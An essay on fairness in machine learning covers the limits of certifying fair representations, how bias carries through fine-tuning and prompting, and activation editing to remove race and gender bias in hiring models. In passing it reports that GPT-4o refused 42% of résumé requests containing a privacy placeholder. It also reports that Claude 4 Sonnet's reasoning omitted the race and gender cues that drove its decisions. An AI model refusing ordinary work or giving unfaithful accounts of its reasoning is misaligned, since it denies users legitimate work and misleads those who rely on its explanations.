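Lechner and colleagues prove that removing a feature can make decisions either more or less fair, for a wide class of features that includes some with no statistical link to group membership. This is a problem for any central standard that consists of a list of forbidden fields. One of their examples is "ban the box", a policy that stops employers from using applicants' criminal records. Whether it makes hiring fairer depends on what else the employer can see.

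### What is possible for a known population

These theorems leave open the case in which the producer knows the population, the task and each person's group. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows that the producer can then build an encoding that guarantees demographic parity for every rule, with no loss of accuracy beyond what parity itself requires.

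In the earlier hiring example, 50 of the 100 applicants in A are qualified, and 30 of the 100 in B. To apply the method, the producer ranks the applicants within each group by how likely they are to be qualified, then cuts both lists into slices of the top 30, the next 20 and the last 50. The code shows only which slice a person is in. An employer can accept or reject only whole slices, so it always takes the same number from each group.

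If the employer accepts the top slice, it misses 20 qualified people in A. If it accepts the top two slices, it hires every qualified person in A along with 20 unqualified people from B. Either way, it makes 20 wrong decisions. No rule that selects equal numbers from each group can do better, because the number it picks will differ from 50, from 30 or from both, and the two differences add up to at least 20. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that every method of learning fair representations involves a tradeoff of this kind.

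The method has practical drawbacks. When a cut falls among people with identical records, the producer has to divide them at random, so two such applicants may get different codes. Agarwal and Deshpande also assume complete knowledge of the population, which no real producer has. Finally, the ranking is for one job, so an employer hiring for a different post would find people in the wrong slices. If that employer also drew different applicants, the slices might no longer hold equal shares of each group.

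### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) offer the most direct reply to the theorems. They accept that a shift in the population can break any guarantee, and ask what a producer can promise when the population stays the same. Even then, they promise only approximate fairness, and only on tasks for which the encoding gives good predictions, but the producer doesn't need to know those tasks in advance.

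A representation can hide group membership and still be unfair in some uses. Suppose half of each group has code 1, but in group A these are the people who will repay a loan, and in group B they are the people who will default. The codes reveal nothing about anyone's group, and a bank that approves everyone with code 1 meets demographic parity, yet it approves every good borrower in A and none in B. If the codes had predicted repayment well across the whole population, code 1 could not have marked repayers in one group and defaulters in the other.

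Shen and colleagues therefore measure two properties of an encoding. The first, α, is how far it reveals the group: the best possible guesser is right (50 + 50α)% of the time, averaged over the groups. The second, β, is how far it falls short of predicting the outcome: the best possible predictor is right (100 − 50β)% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes. They then prove that

unfairness ≤ C × (the larger of α and β)

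for seven measures of unfairness, which cover selection rates, error rates and whether scores mean the same thing in each group. C is a number that depends on the measure, the sizes of the groups and their success rates.

If α and β are both zero, all seven kinds of unfairness disappear. But α and β can both be zero only if the groups have equal success rates. Lechner and colleagues found the same exception. When the rates differ, an encoding that predicts the outcome perfectly must reveal something about the group.

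Shen and colleagues tested their method on American census records, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained the encoding without specifying the prediction task, then used it to predict who earned more than $50,000. For each gap, the table gives the measured figure, followed in brackets by the worst case their theory allows.

| | Ordinary encoding | Fair encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in guessing sex | 84.6% | 57.3% |
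| Accuracy in predicting high income | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| Gap in positive predictions between the sexes | 17.7 points (69.2) | 2.9 points (14.6) |
| The same gap among actual high earners | 9.6 points (100) | 3.8 points (100) |

The fair encoding reduced both gaps but lowered accuracy by 13 points. For actual high earners, the guaranteed limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Shen and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case figures "aren't very useful". A producer could tell a regulator that the encoding worked well in this test, but could not promise that it would treat qualified people equally in the next task.

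The guarantees were much stronger for photographs of objects on a robotic arm, where the protected attribute was the object's colour, which was unrelated to its shape, size or background. The worst-case gap in error rates fell to between 9 and 32 points, depending on the task, and the measured gaps were 1 point or less. But this is the easy case, because each colour had the same success rates. In hiring and lending, people mostly argue about fairness because the recorded success rates differ between groups.

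Shen and colleagues also argue that it matters less if their guarantee leaves out tasks that are predicted badly, since nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate classifier. That seems optimistic, because an employer can buy a screening tool without knowing it is inaccurate, and a malicious user doesn't need accuracy.

### How published methods fare on new tasks

In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found that developers of fair representations say their encodings will serve many unknown tasks, but most test an encoding mainly on the task they used to train it.

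Such a test can't distinguish a rich encoding from an almost empty one. Suppose a producer trains an encoding to predict high income, then keeps only the predicted "yes" or "no". The accuracy and fairness scores on that task stay the same. Fairness also becomes easier to certify, because only four rules are possible: accept everyone, accept no one, follow the prediction or reverse it. But a team that wanted to predict anything else would have almost nothing to work with.

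Pouget and colleagues retested five published methods on California census records, with sex as the protected attribute, and on hospital records, with patients divided at age 60. For each dataset, they trained each encoding on one task and tested it on four others, ranging from closely related to nearly unrelated. The census training task was to predict whether someone's income was above $50,000. The answers to this task matched the answers to the most closely related test task for 86% of people and the answers to the least related for 55%, where 50% would mean no relation.

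All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on distant ones. On the hospital records, some of the supposedly fair encodings led to larger gaps between older and younger patients than a classifier trained with no fairness step. When Pouget and colleagues trained one of the methods directly on each distant task, it reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness every time, so the poor results were not just due to harder tasks. The ranking of the methods also changed from task to task, so a central body that picked the winner on one test could pick the wrong method for many users.

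Training the encoding to preserve the whole record, instead of the answer to one question, greatly improved one method, FARE, on distant tasks but made it worse on closely related ones. Two other methods improved only slightly on some tasks and remained poor on others. FARE's main advantage is that it can certify a limit on unfairness for every later classifier. But it generally can't calculate that limit for encodings with more than 200 distinct codes, and the versions trained to preserve the whole record had between 200 and 12,800.

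These results cover two datasets and one measure, demographic parity, so they can't show how the methods would do on equalised odds. But the population stayed the same throughout, which made the test easier in one way than real use, where a new task often involves new people too.

### The same numbers in a different setting

A fairness correction would not be portable even between perfectly matched populations. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "portability trap", in which designers reuse a solution made for one social setting in another, where it misleads or does harm. They blame a habit computer scientists learn early, of valuing code that works anywhere. They also point out that assumptions like "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal" may hold in one setting and fail in the next.

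Designers can fall into this trap even within one field. Selbst and colleagues say that concerns about fairness may differ enough between two court districts that a system does not transfer well between them. Suppose the defendants in both districts are statistically identical, so a comparison of the two datasets would show no shift. Suppose also that software labels the same share of defendants in each district as likely to miss their hearings. One court sends these people a text message and a bus ticket, while the other keeps them in jail. If the software wrongly labels more people from one group, that group gets extra bus tickets in the first district and extra weeks in jail in the second.

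The setting also determines which errors matter most. A résumé screen that wrongly passes an applicant loses the employer an hour on an interview, while one that wrongly rejects an applicant ends that person's application. Selbst and colleagues suggest that in criminal justice false alarms may matter more, because they keep people locked up. They add that a judge who follows the software's advice only some of the time can undo the fairness its makers guaranteed.

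The problem is larger for language models, which have far more uses than a credit file. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in its pictures even when asked for historical European and American soldiers and politicians, almost all of whom were white men. The same variety might be welcome in a picture of a modern office. Anthis, Lum and colleagues discuss this case in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) and argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its populations and uses, because these have different requirements.

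Anthis and colleagues also show why nobody can simply strip group information out of text. In their example, Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country" to hide Alice's national origin, the reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil and spoke the language.

Racist property deeds are a more serious example. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American deeds included racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes how researchers used machine learning to find these clauses in the records of Santa Clara County, California, so that officials could redact them. The researchers identified about 7,500 deeds with covenants, recorded between 1907 and 1974. They also found that a small number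 of developers were responsible for a disproportionate share.

To do this, a model has to recognise racist language. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn that a model "de-biased" to avoid producing such language might no longer be usable for this task, even though the task is meant to address the effects of discrimination.

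The warning is hypothetical, since Raman and colleagues did not test a corrected model on the deeds. The effect of a correction would depend largely on the method. A developer could train a chatbot not to write racist clauses and leave its ability to recognise them largely intact. Removing the associations from the internal representation would be riskier, because recognition relies on them too. The county, unlike the developer, could quickly check whether a corrected model still recognised the clauses by running it on a few hundred deeds that clerks had already read.

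### What a central body can still require

The theorems apply no matter who builds the encoding, so they apply to local correction too. A recruitment agency that corrects its embedding in January may have different applicants by June, and a bank may use one encoding for both mortgages and credit cards. But a deployer can see its own applicants and knows its own task, so it is better placed to notice when a correction has stopped working.

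The theorems rule out a certificate that a producer issues once for every later use, but not a single definition of fairness. A central definition such as the four-fifths rule avoids this problem because, if a change in the applicants widens the gap, the employer can see it in its own selections.

A central standard could also set a minimum. Raman and colleagues think a general rule can't prescribe fair outcomes for a model with unknown uses, but they still expect developers to fix "clear and egregious" problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. People can object to such a dataset without knowing the population or the task. Even this minimum would need an exception for the covenant project, because a model that finds racist clauses has to learn from examples of them.

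A central body could instead prescribe a procedure and let each deployer measure the figures locally. Raman and colleagues favour this approach, and Anthis and colleagues call for standards of developer responsibility and tests designed for each context. A regulator might require every certificate to state the population and task it covers, and require each deployer to compare its own applicants with that population before relying on the certificate. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which derives further limits of this kind, warns against concluding that work on fairness is futile. It argues that fairness depends on explicit assumptions and choices, and a procedure can at least make deployers write these down.

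Measuring fairness wherever decisions are made gives up much of what made fair representations attractive. In McNamara and colleagues' scheme, the regulator could check one encoding without having to check the banks. Pouget and colleagues likewise say that fair representations are appealing because auditing every team's model separately is expensive. Somebody would have to pay for those audits. The regulator would also need to see the decisions, because a lender that wants to exclude a group can't be trusted to report its own figures.

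## Does a correction last through later stages of the pipeline?

A developer might correct bias in a language model before releasing it, and a recruitment agency might then train the model further on ten years of its own hiring decisions. If this training overwrites the correction, the agency has to deal with the bias, because nobody else has the finished system. The developer has to deal with it if the model's original bias survives whatever the agency does. The choice between local and central correction therefore depends partly on how much of an early bias, or of an early fix, remains in the finished system, which experiments can measure.

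Whether a correction lasts depends on how the deployer adapts the model. A developer's first and largest round of training, called pre-training, produces a base model. A deployer can fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on examples of one task. This changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Or the deployer can leave the weights unchanged and give the model written instructions, called a prompt. Bias transfer is the extent to which bias measured in the base model reappears after either kind of adaptation.

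### A bias score that predicted little

Researchers correcting embeddings long assumed that a fairer embedding would make a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no research that had confirmed this, so they tested it. They trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and raised and lowered the bias of each. They then compared each version's WEAT score with the bias of an application built on it.

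One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a system that associates farmers with men may pick the nurse. The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked whether it worked equally well for tweets aimed at different groups.

No relationship between WEAT score and bias in the final task held across all the experiments. On the pronoun task, a lower score went with less bias for word2vec but not for fastText. On English hate speech, a lower score went with a smaller gap between groups in the share of hate speech detected when the finished vectors were adjusted, but with a larger gap when the training text was rebalanced. Customers of a developer that advertised a low WEAT score would therefore have learned very little about bias in their own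 applications.

Later training can't have caused this, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained only the software on top. Part of the cause was that the two measures often covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT lists drawn from the words in each application's own test. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun task but stayed close to zero for hate speech.

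*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a measure of a language model's internal bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications, and recomputed it on a different set of sentences. The recomputed measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. So a developer's bias score is most informative when it covers the text a deployer will use, but the developer seldom has that text.

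### When the deployer trains the model further

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left open what happens when a deployer retrains the whole model. Two teams tested this on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that an early correction can survive later fine-tuning. They added a stage between pre-training and the deployer's fine-tuning, in which the model learned to detect hate speech with a penalty that grew the more its prediction changed when a group word such as "muslim" was deleted. They then discarded the final layer, which makes the classification, and fine-tuned the rest again with no correction. In the simplest test, each stage used half of the same set of posts from the social network Gab. Smaller gaps are better in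 the table below.

| | Gap in false alarms, Gab posts | Gap in false alarms, template sentences | Harmless news sentences passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra stage, no correction | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6% |
| Extra stage without correction | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4% |
| Extra stage with correction | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4% |
| Correction during the final training | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1% |

The early correction halved the gap on the template sentences, although some of this improvement came from the additional training alone. The correction hardly changed the gap on the Gab posts. Correcting during the final training, as a deployer would, worked better on every measure. But Jin and colleagues point out that this requires data labelled by group, a choice of fairness measure, and fresh work for each new task. Many deployers can't do all of that, and for them an early correction that partly lasts is better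 than none.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that correcting a model before fine-tuning barely changed the bias of the finished classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns deleted. Before fine-tuning, they removed bias from the model's word vectors by a method much like hard debiasing. This weakened the base model's gender associations as intended, but the finished classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even at 50 times the standard strength, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same as with no correction.

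Steed and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that started from random weights, without pre-training. Its biases across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pre-trained version, so fine-tuning on the biographies was enough to produce nearly the whole pattern.

A statistical analysis supported this. Where the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large fall in the base model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate. The bias remained when Steed and colleagues rebalanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, so even if the remedy lies with the deployer, as these figures suggest, rebalancing is not enough. It changes how many women appear among the surgeons, but not how their biographies are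 worded.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, ran similar experiments on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. Rebalancing again did nothing, but bias fell in every occupation when they deleted the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" from the biographies. They found those words by searching BERT's vectors for the two pronouns' neighbours. The deployer's correction thus relied on gender information in the developer's representation, and the search would have been harder if the developer had thoroughly removed that information.

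Not all of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. Baksi and colleagues also trained BERT to recognise toxic comments, and it labelled the word "gay" as toxic even on its own. Deleting such words from the fine-tuning data helped only if the model had no pre-training. The researchers suspect that BERT had learned the association from abusive uses of the word on the web. If so, a deployer could clean its own data perfectly and still end up with a biased model.

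The two RoBERTa results conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to do a task without relying on group words, then gave it a similar task. Steed and colleagues removed a direction from the word vectors, and Gonen and Goldberg had already shown that this leaves much of the gender information behind. Steed and colleagues see the results as compatible, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what came before. A deployer's fine-tuning could also overwrite a good correction, so a developer's assurance about its base model no longer applies once a customer starts training it.

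### When the deployer only writes a prompt

Many deployers now never change a model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examined four models that people adapt by prompting: Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after prompting so that the results were comparable. They took their test sentences from WinoBias, a standard collection in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the relevant sentences when the pronoun is "he" and 50% when it is "she", its selection bias for carpenters is 30 percentage points towards men. They calculated this bias for 40 occupations, first by letting the model continue the sentence and then by asking it a multiple-choice question.

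The two sets of figures had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate test of other characteristics, the lower bound ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias across occupations lasted, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is. If prompting had halved every occupation's bias, the correlation would still have been 1. Something like this happened in the larger Llama model, where the average bias fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 while the correlation was 0.94. In the smaller model it fell from 36.9 to 27.8, but the whole improvement came from sentences with a correct answer. In ambiguous sentences, the bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. That is a bad sign for hiring, because recruiters most want help when two candidates are hard to separate.

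Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. The table gives the correlation with the model's original pattern for the two most effective prompts. One replaces gendered words with neutral placeholders before asking the real question. The other tells the model the reverse of each stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women.

| Model | Plain prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
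|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The placeholders cut the smaller Llama's average bias to 5.7 points but barely changed the pattern in Mistral or Falcon. Reversed stereotypes inverted the pattern in three models rather than removing it, and failed in Falcon. Asking the smaller Llama to explain or reconsider its answers made it slightly more biased. A deployer could not assume that a prompt that had worked on one model would work on another.

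Plain requests had even less effect. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested them in an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*. Asking the smaller Llama to promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8 points to 25.8, and asking it to embrace misogyny raised it only to 32.8.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers need to make base models fairer, but they note that they measured correlation and make no claim about cause. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the same network produced both sets of answers, and we would expect them to resemble each other. Testing whether correcting the model itself would correct its prompted answers requires changing the weights and measuring the effect.

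### A correction added to a later version

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, changed the model's weights. Their method uses pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one that reverses the stereotype. It trains the model to make the stereotyped sentences less likely and the reversed ones more likely, while keeping its predictions on unrelated text nearly the same. If the model starts to prefer the reversed sentences, the program swaps the two sets and continues training.

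All the changes go into a small set of extra weights added to the originals, so the correction can be copied from one model to another with the same structure. Liu and colleagues trained corrections on two base models, then added them to the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained further to follow requests. The score below is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal.

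| Instruction-tuned model | No correction | Correction learned on the base model | Correction learned on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 50.8 | 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 |

The borrowed corrections worked nearly as well as the ones made for each model, and the models' scores on other language tasks hardly changed. The base models had scored 67.7 and 65.2, so the developers' own instruction tuning had barely changed the stereotypes. Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction tuning in Mistral and Falcon also preserved the pattern of bias, with correlations of 0.98 or more, although it reduced the average bias.

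Liu and colleagues infer that anything fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased, but their experiment doesn't test this. They added the correction after instruction tuning, when no further training could overwrite it, whereas a recruitment agency that fine-tunes a corrected base model trains it after the correction. The score can also miss bias, because a model that strongly favoured the stereotype in half the pairs and its reverse in the other half would get a perfect 50.

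The result suggests a compromise between local and central correction. A developer could make the correction once and publish it as a small separate file. Each deployer could then choose whether to add it after its own fine-tuning, so the agency would load it while the historian would leave it off.

### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring

An agency that uses a commercial chatbot can't load a correction into it, and will probably start by telling it not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this instruction worked, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that it stopped working when the task was more like real hiring.

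The researchers used models to decide whether to interview candidates, based on real résumés from the information technology sector. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In this simple setting, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points for the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

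Karvonen and Marks then added text a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points.

The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and whether that is bias or redress depends on the norm for hiring. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size.

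Small changes in the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap in the Meta setting disappeared. It came back when the prompt included the condition that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. After testing its prompt, an agency could add one sentence about a competitive vacancy and change how the system treats candidates.

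Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés flipped when the name changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those 63 cases.

This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The developer can't certify a model for an employer whose careers page it has never read. The employer has the page and can run the test, but has little reason to if the model has already passed a standard one. If the employer does find a gap, it would naturally try to fix it with the same instruction that has just failed.

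### Removing the name

A deployer can also change the model's input. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared this with an anti-bias instruction in a Japanese setting. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, put 12 male and 12 female names on each, and had five models score the candidates out of ten.

Women scored 0.16 points higher on average than men with identical qualifications. The preference was significant in four of the five models, all but Llama 3.3 70B. An instruction in Japanese to disregard name and gender completely made no significant difference, though only one wording was tested and another might do better. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of the effect.

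Two résumés that differ only in the name become identical when the name is removed, so a model has no basis for treating them differently. Real résumés contain other clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on their résumés with membership of a college alumni network. Open-weight models then favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An agency could delete the colleges too, but it would lose information it may legitimately want and would still have to identify other clues.

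Removing names also triggered a safeguard that the deployer did not control. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter published by OpenAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests containing the filter's placeholder.

### Editing the model while it runs

Karvonen and Marks wanted a correction that would work for names, colleges and clues nobody had thought of. Their method, affine concept editing, adjusts the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text and passes to the next layer. A model computes new activations for every input, so the method makes its adjustments as the model runs.

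The program first runs the model on a set of short invented scenarios that mention people from two groups, such as Black and White candidates. It then averages the activations for each group, which gives two means, r₊ and r₋.

The difference between the means gives a direction for race. Some positions in the list vary much more than others for unrelated reasons, so the program divides each number in the difference by that position's standard deviation, σ. It then scales the result to length 1:

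u = (r₊ − r₋)/σ, rescaled to length 1

Next, it measures how far each group mean lies along this direction and takes the midpoint:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

When the model later reads a résumé, the program shifts each activation v along the direction until it sits at the midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the group means are (8, 5) and (2, 1), and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the means is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations and (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. The means lie at 8.8 and 2.0 along this direction, so the midpoint is 5.4. An activation of (9, 4) lies at 8.6, and moving it along the direction to the midpoint gives (7.08, 1.44). An activation of (3, 0) lies at 1.8 and moves to (5.16, 2.88). Both now lie at 5.4, so the direction no longer separates them, although they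 still differ in other respects.

The program does this for race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text. Hard debiasing would have set the value to zero instead of 5.4. Karvonen and Marks tried that first, and it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, probably because zero can be far from any value the later layers received in training, while the midpoint lies between two values similar to those they received.

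In the settings Karvonen and Marks tested, the gaps after the edit were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The directions came from the invented scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés and reduced the gaps between colleges. This is stronger evidence than a better WEAT score would be, because Karvonen and Marks measured the decisions themselves, on material not used to build the correction.

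The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general ability, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias before the correction, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

The test was still simpler than real recruitment. It generally had no detailed job descriptions, and it covered only two races and two genders. An agency in India that wanted to neutralise caste would have to write its own scenarios and find its own direction, but it would not have to retrain the model, and it could switch the edit off for other work.

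### Side effects

Other internal edits work on features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a beard or a legal argument. Feature steering changes a model's behaviour by turning features up or down, and the usual way to remove a bias is to turn off the features associated with it.

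This can have serious drawbacks. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from the representations of celebrity photographs, then used those representations to classify hair colour. The middle column below shows how far the gender mix of the retrieved photographs departs from that of the whole collection, so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy for the group the classifier gets wrong most often, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

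| Edit | Gender imbalance | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Turn off the gender features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove one direction built from those features | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The same, adjusted to protect accuracy | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Turning off the features halved the imbalance but made the classifier almost useless for the worst-served group. Bărbălau and colleagues' method did better on both counts. The adjusted version kept the original accuracy but lost more than half the improvement in balance. Somebody has to choose between the last two methods, and a company that retrieves stock photographs might choose differently from one that classifies medical images, which is an argument for letting each deployer decide.

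Bărbălau and colleagues also warn that reducing one bias can amplify another, a problem their method does not address. A deployer that corrected for gender bias and then tested only for gender bias would not notice if the model's treatment of older applicants had got worse. The researchers also cite work on language models in which turning off several features at once to erase a topic had side effects at least as large as those of existing techniques. A developer with a broad set of tests is more likely to catch such effects, but a deployer is more likely to catch those specific to its own task.

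### Who can reach the weights

Karvonen and Marks found gaps in both commercial and open-weight models, but they could edit only the open-weight ones. An employer using GPT-4o could have measured the same 6-to-9-point gap but could not have applied the remedy. Customers use Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini through a connection to the developer's computers. Hoffstedde and colleagues write that prompts are among the few corrections available for these models, since fine-tuning and editing representations need direct access to the weights.

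| What the deployer controls | Corrections open to it |
|---|---|
| Only what goes in and how it uses what comes out | Anti-bias instructions, removing names, changing the decision rule, choosing another model |
| The weights as well | Fine-tuning on its own data, loading a published correction, editing activations |

The right to correct a representation is therefore of little use to a deployer that can't access that representation. The Word Embeddings Navigator could assume access, because anyone could download an embedding and change its numbers. With a closed model, the developer decides how much correction its customers can do, even if it doesn't want to decide what counts as bias. For example, Anthropic extracted features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but a customer sending résumés to that model could not have turned any of them off.

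A developer could offer the edit as a setting without releasing the weights. A recruiter might turn it on to neutralise gender in its screening, while an archive might leave it off. But the developer would choose which settings to provide, so the Indian agency could correct for caste only if the developer had included that option. A more open tool would let customers supply their own scenarios and compute their own directions on the developer's machines.

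Open weights remove this limit, but editing activations still takes hardware and skill that a small agency may not have, and Bărbălau and colleagues' method requires a new sparse autoencoder for each model. Open weights also help the lender that wants to exclude a group, because it could push activations away from the midpoint instead of towards it. Keeping the weights closed can block that lender's edit, but it also blocks a fair-minded recruiter's.

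## Does local tuning remove bias or add the tuner's own?

The entrenchment objection is that local tuning may remove a bias that came from the text and replace it with the tuner's own. Even a fair-minded recruiter who can edit a representation has to decide what fair treatment is, and may get it wrong. In local correction, the same person usually identifies the problem, makes the change and judges the result, so if they think of nursing as women's work without noticing it, nothing in the procedure will reveal this. The change then becomes part of the numbers that later systems take as input, where it looks no different from what came from the text.

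The Navigator makes all of these steps easy. It lets users adjust vectors by any criteria they choose. The changes immediately reach any application that reads the live embedding, which Powell and colleagues consider a benefit.

Powell and colleagues' own demonstration shows what can go wrong. To improve "science" in the Google News embedding, they raised its similarity to "physics" to 0.87, then moved it towards five words they chose: "anthropology", "zoology", "paleontology", "psychobiology" and "developmental psychology". The ten nearest neighbours of "science" were then all names of disciplines, and they judged the new list "far more reasonable" than the old one.

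The new list is cleaner, but it leaves out physics, astronomy and mathematics. The original list contained junk, but it also included "mathematics" and "physics astronomy". The tenth word on the new list scores 0.71, so "physics" must have dropped from 0.87 to about that or lower, and the second adjustment undid much of the first. Powell and colleagues do not comment on this. An anthropology library might be happy with the result, but for a physics archive the repair would have introduced a new fault.

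### Swapping one stereotype for another

Powell and colleagues themselves warn that a tuner unaware of her own implicit biases may replace one stereotype with another and make the bias worse. They advise involving several people and having tuners take an online test of their implicit biases beforehand.

Their names strategy, which moved the neighbours of "mary" towards "science", could have caused such a swap unintentionally. The names nearest to "mary" in a *New York Times* embedding probably belong to women with similar backgrounds, since Speer found that embeddings treat names from different ethnic groups differently. If so, "susan" may have moved towards science while "lakshmi" stayed put. The measured gap between men and women would then shrink while a gap between groups of women opened. Nobody checked for this, and a WEAT score built on words like "she" and "her" could not have shown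 it.

An implicit-bias test would be little help here. It might show that a tuner associates science with men, but she probably suspects that already, which is why she is making the edit. It would not show that "mary" is a narrow place to start, which a colleague with a very different name might well notice.

Having more tuners also brings in more opinions about what counts as bias. Powell and colleagues queried the Google News embedding for a male counterpart to "sassy" and got "swaggering", "cocky", "suave", "brash" and "genial". A similar query for a female counterpart to "snappy" returned "sassy", "perky", "cutesy", "bitchy" and "saucy". They thought the women's list was more negative, but called this "admittedly a subjective judgement". Most people would probably agree that "bitchy" is negative, but they could disagree about whether "perky" is worse than "cocky".

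### Lay people correct a loan model

Powell and colleagues tested the Navigator only on their own edits. The closest evidence on how other people's corrections turn out comes from lending experiments that changed a model's training data and weights. These experiments test people's judgement about fairness rather than their skill at moving vectors.

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, trained a model to accept or refuse loan applications and recruited 58 people without a background in AI to correct it. Each had 20 minutes with 1,000 of the model's decisions. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and say how much weight the model should give to each of 49 facts about the applicant. The researchers then added the marked applications to the training data, reversing the outcome of every "unfair" one, and retrained the model. They did this once with everyone's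 feedback pooled and again for each participant separately.

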